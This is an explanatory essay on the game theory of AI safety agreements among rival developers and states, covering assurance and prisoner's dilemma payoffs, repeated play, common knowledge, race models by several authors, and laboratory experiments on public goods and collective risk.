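# Cooperation on AI safety among parties with different private motives, and what happens when the motives become common knowledge

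## Safety agreements, private motives and common knowledge

An AI safety agreement is any arrangement, binding or voluntary, in which developers or states limit what they build or how fast they build it, provided others do too. It may be a treaty with inspectors or an informal slowdown like the one the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

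The parties to a safety agreement are usually rivals. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) borrows Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's definition of arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, and cites as precedents American and Soviet limits on strategic arms, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Paris Agreement on emissions. For AI, Gan examines a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. A country that holds back alone exposes itself to its rival. Both gain if both hold back, though each could still gain something by advancing in secret.

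An agreement specifies what the parties will do but not their reasons for doing it. A laboratory that fears a catastrophe can sign the same agreement as one that wants to slow its competitor, and an outsider cannot tell from the text which is which. The reasons matter later, when one signatory has held back and the other has to decide whether to do the same.

### What signatories want and what they believe

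Signatories can differ in how much they would mind a disaster, how likely they think one is, how much they would gain from being ahead, and what side benefits they would get from signing.

A firm that cares only about profit can still have a reason to slow down to avoid a disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two such firms, to which a disaster matters only because it permanently ends both firms' profits. They note that the firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the losses to everyone else.

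How likely the disaster seems is separate from how bad it would be, though the two are easily confused. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that the value a company expects from an action depends on both. Two laboratories may consider the same catastrophe equally bad and still choose different actions because one puts its probability at 20% and the other at 1%.

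The benefit of being ahead is less certain than talk of a race suggests. Askell and colleagues list the usual first-mover advantages: patents or secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. But second movers can learn from the leader's research and enter once regulations are clearer, and the paper cites work according to which such advantages are often greater. How much a laboratory wants to lead therefore depends partly on its own guess about the market. A government has a different motive, since it fears losing technological leadership to a foreign program.

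A signatory may also gain side benefits from an agreement. It may earn a reputation for care, see its rivals slow down, or persuade a government to regulate lightly. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to forestall government regulation, and outsiders readily suspect such motives. When the head of Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that the leading laboratories coordinate, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

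A party's motives can include wanting to avoid disaster, gain a lead or obtain side benefits. Its estimate of the probability of disaster is a belief, which new evidence can change without changing those motives. Any real laboratory will have mixed motives because its investors, managers and staff want different things. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they sought only profit, though they consider this a pessimistic and implausible simplification. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

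### Two types of party and two games

Game theory represents such reasons as payoffs, numbers that are higher for outcomes a party prefers. Suppose two developers have signed an agreement. Each chooses between restraint (keeping to the agreed limit) and racing (developing as fast as possible) without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and are the smallest set that distinguishes two kinds of party.

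| The party's own action | Payoff if the rival restrains | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance type restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance type races | 3 | 2 |
| Lead-seeking type restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Lead-seeking type races | 5 | 2 |

The types differ only in their payoff from racing while the rival holds back. An assurance type gets 3, so it prefers mutual restraint, which gives it 4. A lead-seeking type gets 5, so it prefers to race.

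An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of actions from which no party would gain by switching alone. Two assurance types have two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. If both restrain, a party that switches to racing drops from 4 to 3; if both race, a party that switches to restraint drops from 2 to 0. Each wants to do what the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

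Two lead-seeking types face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by racing, whether its rival restrains (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both restrained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by this ordering of payoffs and notes that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. In a single round, learning more about its rival would therefore not change a lead-seeking type's choice.

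The two games therefore call for different remedies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* contrasts coordination games, where agreements are generally self-enforcing because whoever deviates harms itself, with the prisoner's dilemma, where somebody has to monitor and enforce them. The stag hunt is also easier to solve. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. Even so, mutual racing is an equilibrium between two assurance types, and it remains one in Gan's much more detailed model of a verified pause.

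What would make one laboratory's payoff 3 and another's 5? Suppose that sole leadership is worth 7 to a developer, that racing to get it carries a 20% chance of disaster, and that the developer counts a disaster as a loss of 20. The expected loss is 4, and 7 − 4 = 3, the payoff of an assurance type. Halve the probability to 10% and the payoff becomes 5. It also becomes 5 if the developer minds the disaster half as much, or if it values the lead at 9 instead of 7. A laboratory can therefore arrive at the lead-seeking payoff through optimism about risk, indifference to harm or hunger for the lead, and its conduct in a single round will look the same whichever it is. (A fuller model would let these differences alter the payoff from mutual racing too; the table holds it at 2 for simplicity.)

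Side benefits raise the payoff from restraint. Suppose a lead-seeking type gains an extra 1.5, in reputation or regulatory goodwill, whenever it keeps to the limit. If its rival restrains, its payoff is now 5.5 from restraint and 5 from racing. If its rival races, its payoff is 1.5 from restraint and 2 from racing. It now has the preferences of an assurance type, although it fears disaster no more than before. This works only if the benefit depends on keeping the agreement. A benefit that a party receives for signing, and keeps whatever it does next, gives it a reason to sign but doesn't affect whether it races.

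Which game negotiators are in depends on the payoffs, not on the subject of the negotiation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That is a reasonable first guess, but an agreement to slow down involves both a race and safe practices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs of a single round fit neither game. Two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each, an ordering that theorists call Deadlock, in which nobody has a reason to want an agreement. The risk that players accumulate over the whole race changes this. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore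 the better outcome once the risk exceeds about 13%. Below that figure there is no dilemma, because both players do better when both are unsafe.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that the outcome depends on risk, in a model where firms adjust their speed continuously and safety research advances at its own pace. When the hazard is low relative to profits and to the speed of safety research, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, much as they are between two assurance types. When the hazard is high, racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, even though the firms care only about profit.

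### Repeated play and hidden types

Developers meet more than once, and a party that expects to deal with its rival again has something to lose by racing today. Models of repeated play represent this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a party multiplies a payoff that arrives one round later. A party with a factor of 0.9 counts 10 next round as 9 now. The same number can stand for the chance that there will be a next round. John Nash set out this reading in comments on an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950, in which two colleagues played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. He also described a strategy now called GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other side defects, then defects forever. Against a rival that follows GRIM, a lead-seeking type that races gains 1 today (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of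 4), so it holds back if it cares enough about later rounds. Very fast or discontinuous progress in AI would weaken this incentive because, as Askell and colleagues observe, it would make the situation more like a game that the parties play once.

Unlike the developers in the table, real developers can't look up each other's payoffs. When players have private information, such as their own payoffs, theorists call the game one of incomplete information, and they call a player's private characteristics, taken together, its type. Before play begins, each party has a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible type of rival. The standard solution assumes that these priors are common knowledge. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this assumption can also fail, since one side may believe its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff.

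### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Each student knows this but may think the others don't, so the fact is only mutual knowledge. Once one student mentions it aloud, every student knows that the rest know, and knows that they know this about one another, even though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

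Two developers can end up racing even when each knows that the other is willing to cooperate, if this is not common knowledge. Suppose that both are assurance types, willing to hold back if the other does, and each has correctly worked out that the other is one. Developer A may still fear that developer B takes it for a lead-seeker. A should then expect B to race in self-protection, and A's best reply is to race too.

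Askell and colleagues write that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical to starting cooperation. The phrase covers common knowledge of motives, of beliefs about risk, and of intended actions, and these have different consequences.

When motives are common knowledge, the parties know which game they are in. If both are assurance types, this removes the fear just described, although mutual racing is still an equilibrium and they may still both race. If one is a lead-seeker and the other an assurance type, the lead-seeker will race in a single round whatever the other does, and the assurance type will foresee this and race too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge PD", since only one player has a dominant reason to defect and the other defects because it knows this. If the assurance type had not known the lead-seeker's motives, it might have held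 back.

A rival's beliefs about risk provide evidence about how dangerous the technology is that its desire for the lead does not. A laboratory that puts the chance of disaster at 10%, and then learns that a rival with its own test results puts it at 20%, has some reason to raise its estimate. In the arithmetic above, raising it all the way to 20% would lower the laboratory's payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3 and turn it from a lead-seeking type into an assurance type. Learning that the rival thinks disaster is less likely could likewise lead it to lower its estimate.

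Common knowledge of intended actions bears most directly on what the parties do next. If two assurance types have common knowledge that both will restrain, each gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so both will restrain. The philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on this kind of knowledge, together with common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality. Two lead-seeking types in a single round cannot have common knowledge that both will restrain. Each can announce that it will, but each knows that a rival who believed the announcement would earn 5 by racing.

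## When each signatory's own interest keeps it to the agreement

Two parties that each want the lead cannot keep a safety agreement in a single round, but they can keep one over repeated rounds if breaking it today would leave them sufficiently worse off later. Each needs only to judge that it does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, so their reasons for holding back can differ.

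### Repeating the game

If both signatories in the running example follow GRIM, they race forever after any breach. This threat is credible because racing is either type's best reply to a rival that races, with a payoff of 2 instead of 0.

Write δ for the discount factor. A party that keeps the agreement gets 4 in every round, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). A lead-seeking type that breaks it gets 5 at once and 2 in every later round, or 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). It keeps the agreement when

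4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. At a discount factor of 1/2, keeping the agreement is worth 8 and breaking it is worth 7. At 1/4, keeping it is worth 5.33 and breaking it is worth 5.67. An assurance type would get only 3 by racing first, less than the 4 it already has, so it keeps the agreement at any discount factor, even zero.

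If an assurance type with a discount factor of 0.95 makes an agreement with a lead-seeking type whose factor is 0.3, the lead-seeker breaks it in the first round despite the assurance type's patience. If the lead-seeker's factor is 0.4 instead, the agreement lasts, although one party is avoiding a disaster and the other is only protecting its later payoffs. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends on the party most tempted to defect. If both factors are above 1/3, it lasts whichever type each party is.

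One-third is a low threshold, and it comes from invented payoffs. In general, the threshold is the immediate gain from racing (here 5 − 4) divided by the gap between racing alone and racing together (here 5 − 2). A developer that valued sole leadership at 11 would get 7 from racing alone, by the same arithmetic that earlier gave payoffs of 3 and 5, and would need a factor of at least 3/5.

The threat of punishment also fails if both parties know which round will be the last. A lead-seeker races in that round because no later round remains to punish it, and its rival foresees this and races too. Since both will race in the last round whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two assurance types don't have this problem, since restraint is already each one's best reply to restraint. Even patient parties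 of either type may race from the beginning if each expects the other to do so.

### Pacing and racing under a shared hazard

Every round of the repeated game is the same. But holding back in AI is supposed to give safety research time to catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh include this effect in their model of two firms.

Each firm picks a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives and ends their profits. Until a disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its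 rival's. Each firm discounts future profit at rate r.

Suppose both firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed g and run no risk. Profits grow at rate g(α − β), so the stream of future profits is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current profit. If they race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a constant hazard λ can cut them off, so the stream is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times current profit. Which stream is worth more depends on how much growth the firms give up by pacing and how much danger they avoid.

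Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem separates the low, intermediate and high hazards described earlier with two cutoffs, for firms with identical profit functions. (If the hazard rises as the firms pull further ahead of safety, they use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). Below it, racing is worth more than pacing, and a firm can secure the racing value whatever its rival does, because the rival can't go faster than full speed, so permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. Above it, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never stops racing, so perpetual racing cannot be an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and a firm can't get the better outcome by slowing down alone. In one example with an equivalent hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly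 ahead gets 0.3396 times its current profit if it slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once.

The theorem covers identical firms, but signatories with different motives are not identical. Proposition 3 of the same paper lets each firm have its own profit function. Permanent pacing is then possible if and only if each firm, taken separately, values joint pacing at least as highly as joint racing at every point along the way. The proof runs as follows:

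1. A firm that races always gets at least its joint-racing payoff, so no equilibrium can give it less.
2. If the hazard is not too high, racing is also the best reply to a racing rival. Giving up a unit of capability lowers the logarithm of profit by at least α and saves at most λ/(1 − g) of accumulated hazard. Both firms would therefore carry out a threat to race forever, and it is the harshest punishment available.
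3. If each firm prefers pacing to that punishment, neither departs from the pace.

This example compares three firms when the discount rate is 3, the safety speed is 1/2 and the hazard is a constant 0.9. The values are multiples of each firm's current profit per unit of time.

| Firm | Own-capability return (α) | Rival effect (β) | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Keeps to the pace? |
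|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.345 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.526 | No |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.417 | Yes |

Two firms like A can keep an agreement to pace, and so can A and C. A and B cannot, because B would rather race, even though racing brings a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. A has as much reason to pace as it does in the other pairs, but the hazard would have to reach 1.0 before B was willing to pace.

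B also gains more from pacing, relative to what it earns now, than A does. So a signatory's gain from an agreement is a poor guide to whether it will comply, which depends on how pacing compares with racing. C differs from B only in that its rival's progress hurts it more. This makes a race in which both advance less attractive to C, so it keeps to the pace. In this model, the firm that is more exposed to its competitor is the more reliable partner.

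Patience mattered a great deal in the repeated game, but here, if the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate. This is because each firm sees its rival's speed and responds immediately, so a firm that breaks the agreement never gets to race alone. A delay before a rival's progress becomes visible gives the cheater a head start and makes pacing harder to sustain. If the hazard grows as the race goes on, patience again favours pacing, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages.

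*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports three similar regions for players who commit to being always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above 92.1% it is the only one. Mutual safety is better for both players once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, so between that level and 51.5% they would gain from an agreement that neither would keep without some threat or reward.

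### When one signatory is ahead

The firms above disagreed because they earned their profits differently. Two parties with the same fears and ambitions can also face different temptations if one is ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models two states deciding whether to impose a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance across almost all economically relevant work. Each state chooses to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which removes the risk but slows it down. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, so losing is worth nothing if the winner takes all. A catastrophe does the same amount of harm, C, to each state.

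Roussel and colleagues calculate how large C must be for each state to pause if its rival pauses, and how large it must be if its rival races. This produces four "worlds."

| World | What each state does | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both find it best to pause | Both pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both pause, or both race |
| Preemption | Fear of the rival's lead outweighs fear of catastrophe for both | Both race |
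| Subversion | The leader pauses; the laggard races | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Trust is the game that two assurance types play. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues find Preemption mostly where the two states are nearly level. Subversion has no counterpart in the running example, because there an assurance type always races if it expects its rival to race.

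The formulas in the paper's appendix show how Subversion comes about. Suppose that the winner takes all, that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), and that technological uncertainty is moderate (σ = 0.2). If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.50. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 68%, but the risk of catastrophe reduces the value of racing to about 0.48. So both states would keep a mutual pause.

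Now suppose one state has a lead that would let it win 80% of the time if both did the same. The laggard gets 0.20 from a mutual pause. Racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning to 35%, which is worth 0.24 after allowing for the risk, so it races even though it minds a catastrophe as much as the leader does. The leader still does better by pausing (0.60) than by racing too (0.53), because it has a good chance of winning safely and racing would add to the danger. C would have to rise to about 1.8 before the laggard joined the pause.

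An agreement between two states can thus fail because one of them is behind, even if both sincerely fear the same disaster. But the laggard gains only 0.04 by racing, while the leader loses 0.20, so the leader could compensate the laggard for stopping and still come out ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in which the leader does something similar, sharing some of its technology if the laggard leaves the race. This arrangement works only when the two are not too close in capability.

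Reducing what the winner gains also helps. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the prize, the harm from catastrophe needed for two evenly matched states to keep a mutual pause would fall from 0.76 to 0.23. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 to argue that states have come to see loss of control as more harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer if nothing else changed. But a government that had also become more convinced that the winner takes all might be no more willing to pause than before.

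### Disagreement about how safe each developer is

In the models so far, the parties agree about the danger. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. They can disagree about how much they need to spend on safety to bring the risk down.

In the running example, a lower estimate of the risk is enough to turn an assurance type into a lead-seeking type. So if two laboratories have identical motives but only one expects to make its systems safe easily, that one may need a threat to keep it to the agreement, while the other would comply without one.

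Strengthening the careful developer does not always make everyone safer. Jensen and colleagues test this by halving the price of computing power for one of two developers, first the careful one, which thinks safety is expensive, and then its rival. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer is better if the rival is wildly overconfident, but it often makes a disaster more likely if the two are closer in their beliefs.

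Jensen and colleagues also compare developers that differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, and find many cases where it is safer to help the one that would lose less. A less careful developer that falls behind takes resources from safety to catch up, and its careful rival may be unable to make up for it. If the less careful developer has an advantage instead, it is under less pressure to do this, and the careful one will not reduce safety as much to compete. They observed this in computer solutions at many settings of the model but did not prove it in general. They also assume that every developer knows exactly what the others believe.

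The mechanism was studied in the context of subsidies, but it is also relevant to agreements. Terms that favour the more conscientious signatory may increase the less conscientious one's temptation to break them, and the agreement usually depends on the less conscientious one.

A developer may also believe that it is safer than its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines the effect of this belief in a race to deploy the first artificial general intelligence, AI able to do all human cognitive tasks. Suppose that deploying costs 10, the system is worth 30 to the first developer to deploy it and nothing to the other, the system is safe with probability 0.8, and each developer loses 100 in a catastrophe. The expected payoff from deploying first is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6. If the rival would otherwise deploy an equally safe system first, the expected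 payoff from waiting is −0.2 × 100 = −20, so the developer deploys despite an expected loss of 6.

The expected cost of catastrophe, 20, appears in both figures and cancels out, so Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe would not deter anyone. Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite, that a higher hazard favours pacing. The two papers differ over what happens when one party holds back. Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy instead, so holding back makes nobody safer, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival may hold back as well.

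An agreement is an attempt to move from Tan's situation to theirs. In the example just given, if neither developer deploys, both get 0, which is better than −6. Two developers that expected each other to wait would therefore both wait. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But he also argues that a developer would go back to weighing the risks for itself if it could verify that its rival was far from deploying, which fits these numbers.

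If the developer instead believes that its rival's system has only a 0.6 probability of being safe, letting the rival go first is worth −40, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 14 to 34. Tan calls the extra 20 a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. The developer would now deploy even if its system had no commercial value, because deploying would be worth −30 and letting the rival go first −40. The premium rises with the loss from a catastrophe, so the more a developer fears catastrophe, the stronger its incentive to deploy first. Tan calls this the Saviour's Trap. Both developers can fall into it at once if each believes its own system is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

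Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has presented his company as a corrective to less responsible rivals. The statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted the lead for profit would have every reason to say the same.

The trap and the desire for the lead need different remedies. A developer caught in the trap wants its rival's unsafe system not to exist, and it would keep an agreement if it trusted its rival to do the same. It becomes dangerous when it doubts that its rival will. A lead-seeker in the single-round game races whether or not it trusts its rival.

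### More parties, domestic politics and changing motives

All but one of the models above have only two players. Jensen and colleagues' model allows more, but they analyse mainly the two-player case. With more signatories, it is more likely that at least one will be tempted enough to break the agreement. If each party had a 90% chance, independently of the others, of finding it worthwhile to keep its word, an agreement between two parties would have an 81% chance of holding, and an agreement among six would have a 53% chance.

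*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger. Each counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds, and that share shrinks as laboratories join. More laboratories therefore make each one race harder, provided that the total hazard at a given level of research doesn't depend on their number. Gan illustrates this with a scenario whose numbers are not meant as estimates of the real risk. In it, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If one laboratory adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets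 only part of the benefit.

The threat to race forever is also less targeted with three or more parties, because it punishes signatories that kept their word along with the one that didn't. Those signatories may prefer to overlook a breach by a minor competitor, which encourages further breaches.

Treating a state or a company as a single player leaves out its internal politics. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration plays its own game to keep power, on a four-year presidential cycle, and that this may lead it to depart from the country's long-term interest. In the repeated game, elections can lower the discount factor. A lead-seeking government that cared only about its time in office, and thought it had less than a one-in-three chance of still being in power in the next round, would break the agreement even if the country as a whole would gain by keeping it. A laboratory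 whose managers expected investors to replace them could break it for the same reason.

The models also assume that each party's payoffs stay fixed or change foreseeably. Real motives shift when a company goes public or a new government takes office, and the prize grows as systems improve. In Tan's example, waiting is better than deploying only while the system is worth less than 37.5. Above that figure, a developer would deploy even if it were sure its rival would wait. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar if their game ran over time: a state would pause until it had more to gain from getting ahead than from further safety work. Even if every signatory has good reason to keep an agreement when it signs, and none misrepresents its motives, one can later abandon it because its payoffs have changed.

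## Experiments on cooperation among people with unequal stakes

The models above assume that each party works out its own interest and acts on it. Economists test this assumption by paying people to play similar games. The players in the experiments below know the rules and how much money everyone can win or lose, but not how much the others care about fairness, the group or doing better than other players. The experimenter controls the money at stake and has to infer these other motives from the players' choices.

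### Conditional cooperation

In a public-goods game, each member of a group divides some tokens between a private account and a common pot. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member, so contributing it cost its owner 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. Each student got 32 if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed, but a student who contributed nothing while the others contributed everything got 44. The monetary payoffs therefore form a four-player prisoner's dilemma.

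The students stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. Half of them contributed more when the others did, a pattern known as conditional cooperation. About a third contributed nothing, regardless of what the others did. So half the students behaved roughly like assurance types, although they had the monetary payoffs of lead-seeking types.

Conditional cooperators tend to stop contributing once they meet free riders. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, studied what happens when cooperators know that they are among themselves. They grouped players by their earlier contributions and told the players about the sorting. Groups of known cooperators kept contributing more than even the most cooperative randomly formed groups. Groups of known free riders also cooperated for a time,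 until their contributions collapsed. Two lead-seeking types in the repeated game would do the same if they knew that the game would end but did not reason all the way back from the last round.

The cooperators grouped together were more alike than the members of the random groups and knew they were, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that knowledge.

Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, compared groups whose members were all alike with groups in which some members had more to contribute or earned more from the shared pot. Without punishment, every kind of group drifted towards free riding. When members could punish one another, contributions stabilised, but different kinds of group enforced different ideas of a fair share. Reuben and Riedl also surveyed uninvolved people, who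 disagreed about whether contributions should be equal or in proportion to means or benefits. Unequal parties to an agreement may therefore need to settle what counts as compliance before they can punish violations.

### A shared target and unequal means

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) adds the risk of a disaster to the ordinary public-goods game. Each of six players starts with €40 and contributes €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, the players lose their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

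A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and only €4 when it is 90%. At the highest risk, the game is therefore close to the one between two assurance types, because a player gains by contributing if enough others do, and otherwise wastes the money.

Only about half the groups reached the target even at a 90% risk, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* recounts that most of the groups in the original study missed by a small margin. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, since the players pay nearly the full cost of prevention and still face the disaster.

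Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, used the same game to study inequality and pledges. They recruited 240 students at the University of Magdeburg, formed 40 groups of six and set the risk at 50%. A computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In the unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players had €28 left and the "rich" players still had €40. In half of the groups of each kind, players could make non-binding pledges about how much they intended to contribute, once after round 3 and again after round 7.

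Without pledges, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached the target. With pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups did. The rise from two to six among unequal groups is a promising sign that communication helps, but with ten groups in each treatment it could be chance (p = 0.085 on a one-sided test). Tavoni and colleagues describe the effect of communication more strongly, as dramatic.

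The payoffs help to explain why inequality made success harder. If everyone contributed €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a rich player would end with €26, against an expected €20 if nobody contributed. A poor player could expect €14 either way. Splitting the remaining contributions equally therefore gave the poor players, who were half the group, no monetary reason to take part. The same comparison appears in the condition that Fudenberg and Koh derived for pacing, which requires each party separately to do at least as well under the agreement as without it.

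The groups could solve this problem by having the rich pay more. In the groups that succeeded, rich and poor players contributed about €20 each over the whole game, including what the computer had taken. In the groups that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Paying €20 left a rich player with €20, the same amount that player could expect if nobody contributed. The rich players in successful groups gave up almost all their expected gain, either because they wanted a fair result or because they preferred a certain €20 to a gamble.

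The rich players also gave more early on in groups that later succeeded. In round 4, the first in which players had a choice, they contributed €3.17 on average, compared with €2.06 in groups that later failed. This is a correlation, since the rich players chose how much to give, and a group with more cooperative members would do better for other reasons too.

The players' ideas of fairness followed their interests. After the game, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more. Both groups had seen the same rules and the same contributions, so better information about the stakes would not have removed this disagreement. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a later study with the same kind of game, also reports that the poor contributed disproportionately.

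The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model resembles the poor player because it gains too little from a mutual pause on equal terms. In both cases, the better-placed party could pay for the other's cooperation and still gain. But in the experiment, the rich players had to make the offer without being able to bind the poor players to respond, and many did not offer enough.

### An unknown danger threshold

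Unlike AI developers, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the danger begins, so they can advance exactly as fast as is safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much such knowledge matters with 400 students in groups of ten. All the players had the same stakes, so differences in stakes cannot explain the results.

Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. Each member lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. In other treatments, after the players had contributed, a spinning wheel set the loss at between €10 and €20, the threshold at between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

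| What the players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

A single player's payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have contributed 15 chips each. A player who also contributes 15 pays €6. Contributing nothing would save the €6 but forfeit €0.75 in returns and cause the €15 loss, so the player contributes.

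Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each chip in that range lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05, an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, but costs €1. The group does better if everyone buys expensive chips, but each player does better by leaving them to the others. The uncertain threshold has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although the players fear the loss and want money as much as before.

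Two signatories that behave like lead-seekers may therefore be reacting to uncertainty about when AI becomes dangerous. Learning each other's motives would help them little, and an agreed test for when AI systems become dangerous would help more if they believed it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to other ways of changing the game, such as the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol imposed on countries outside it.

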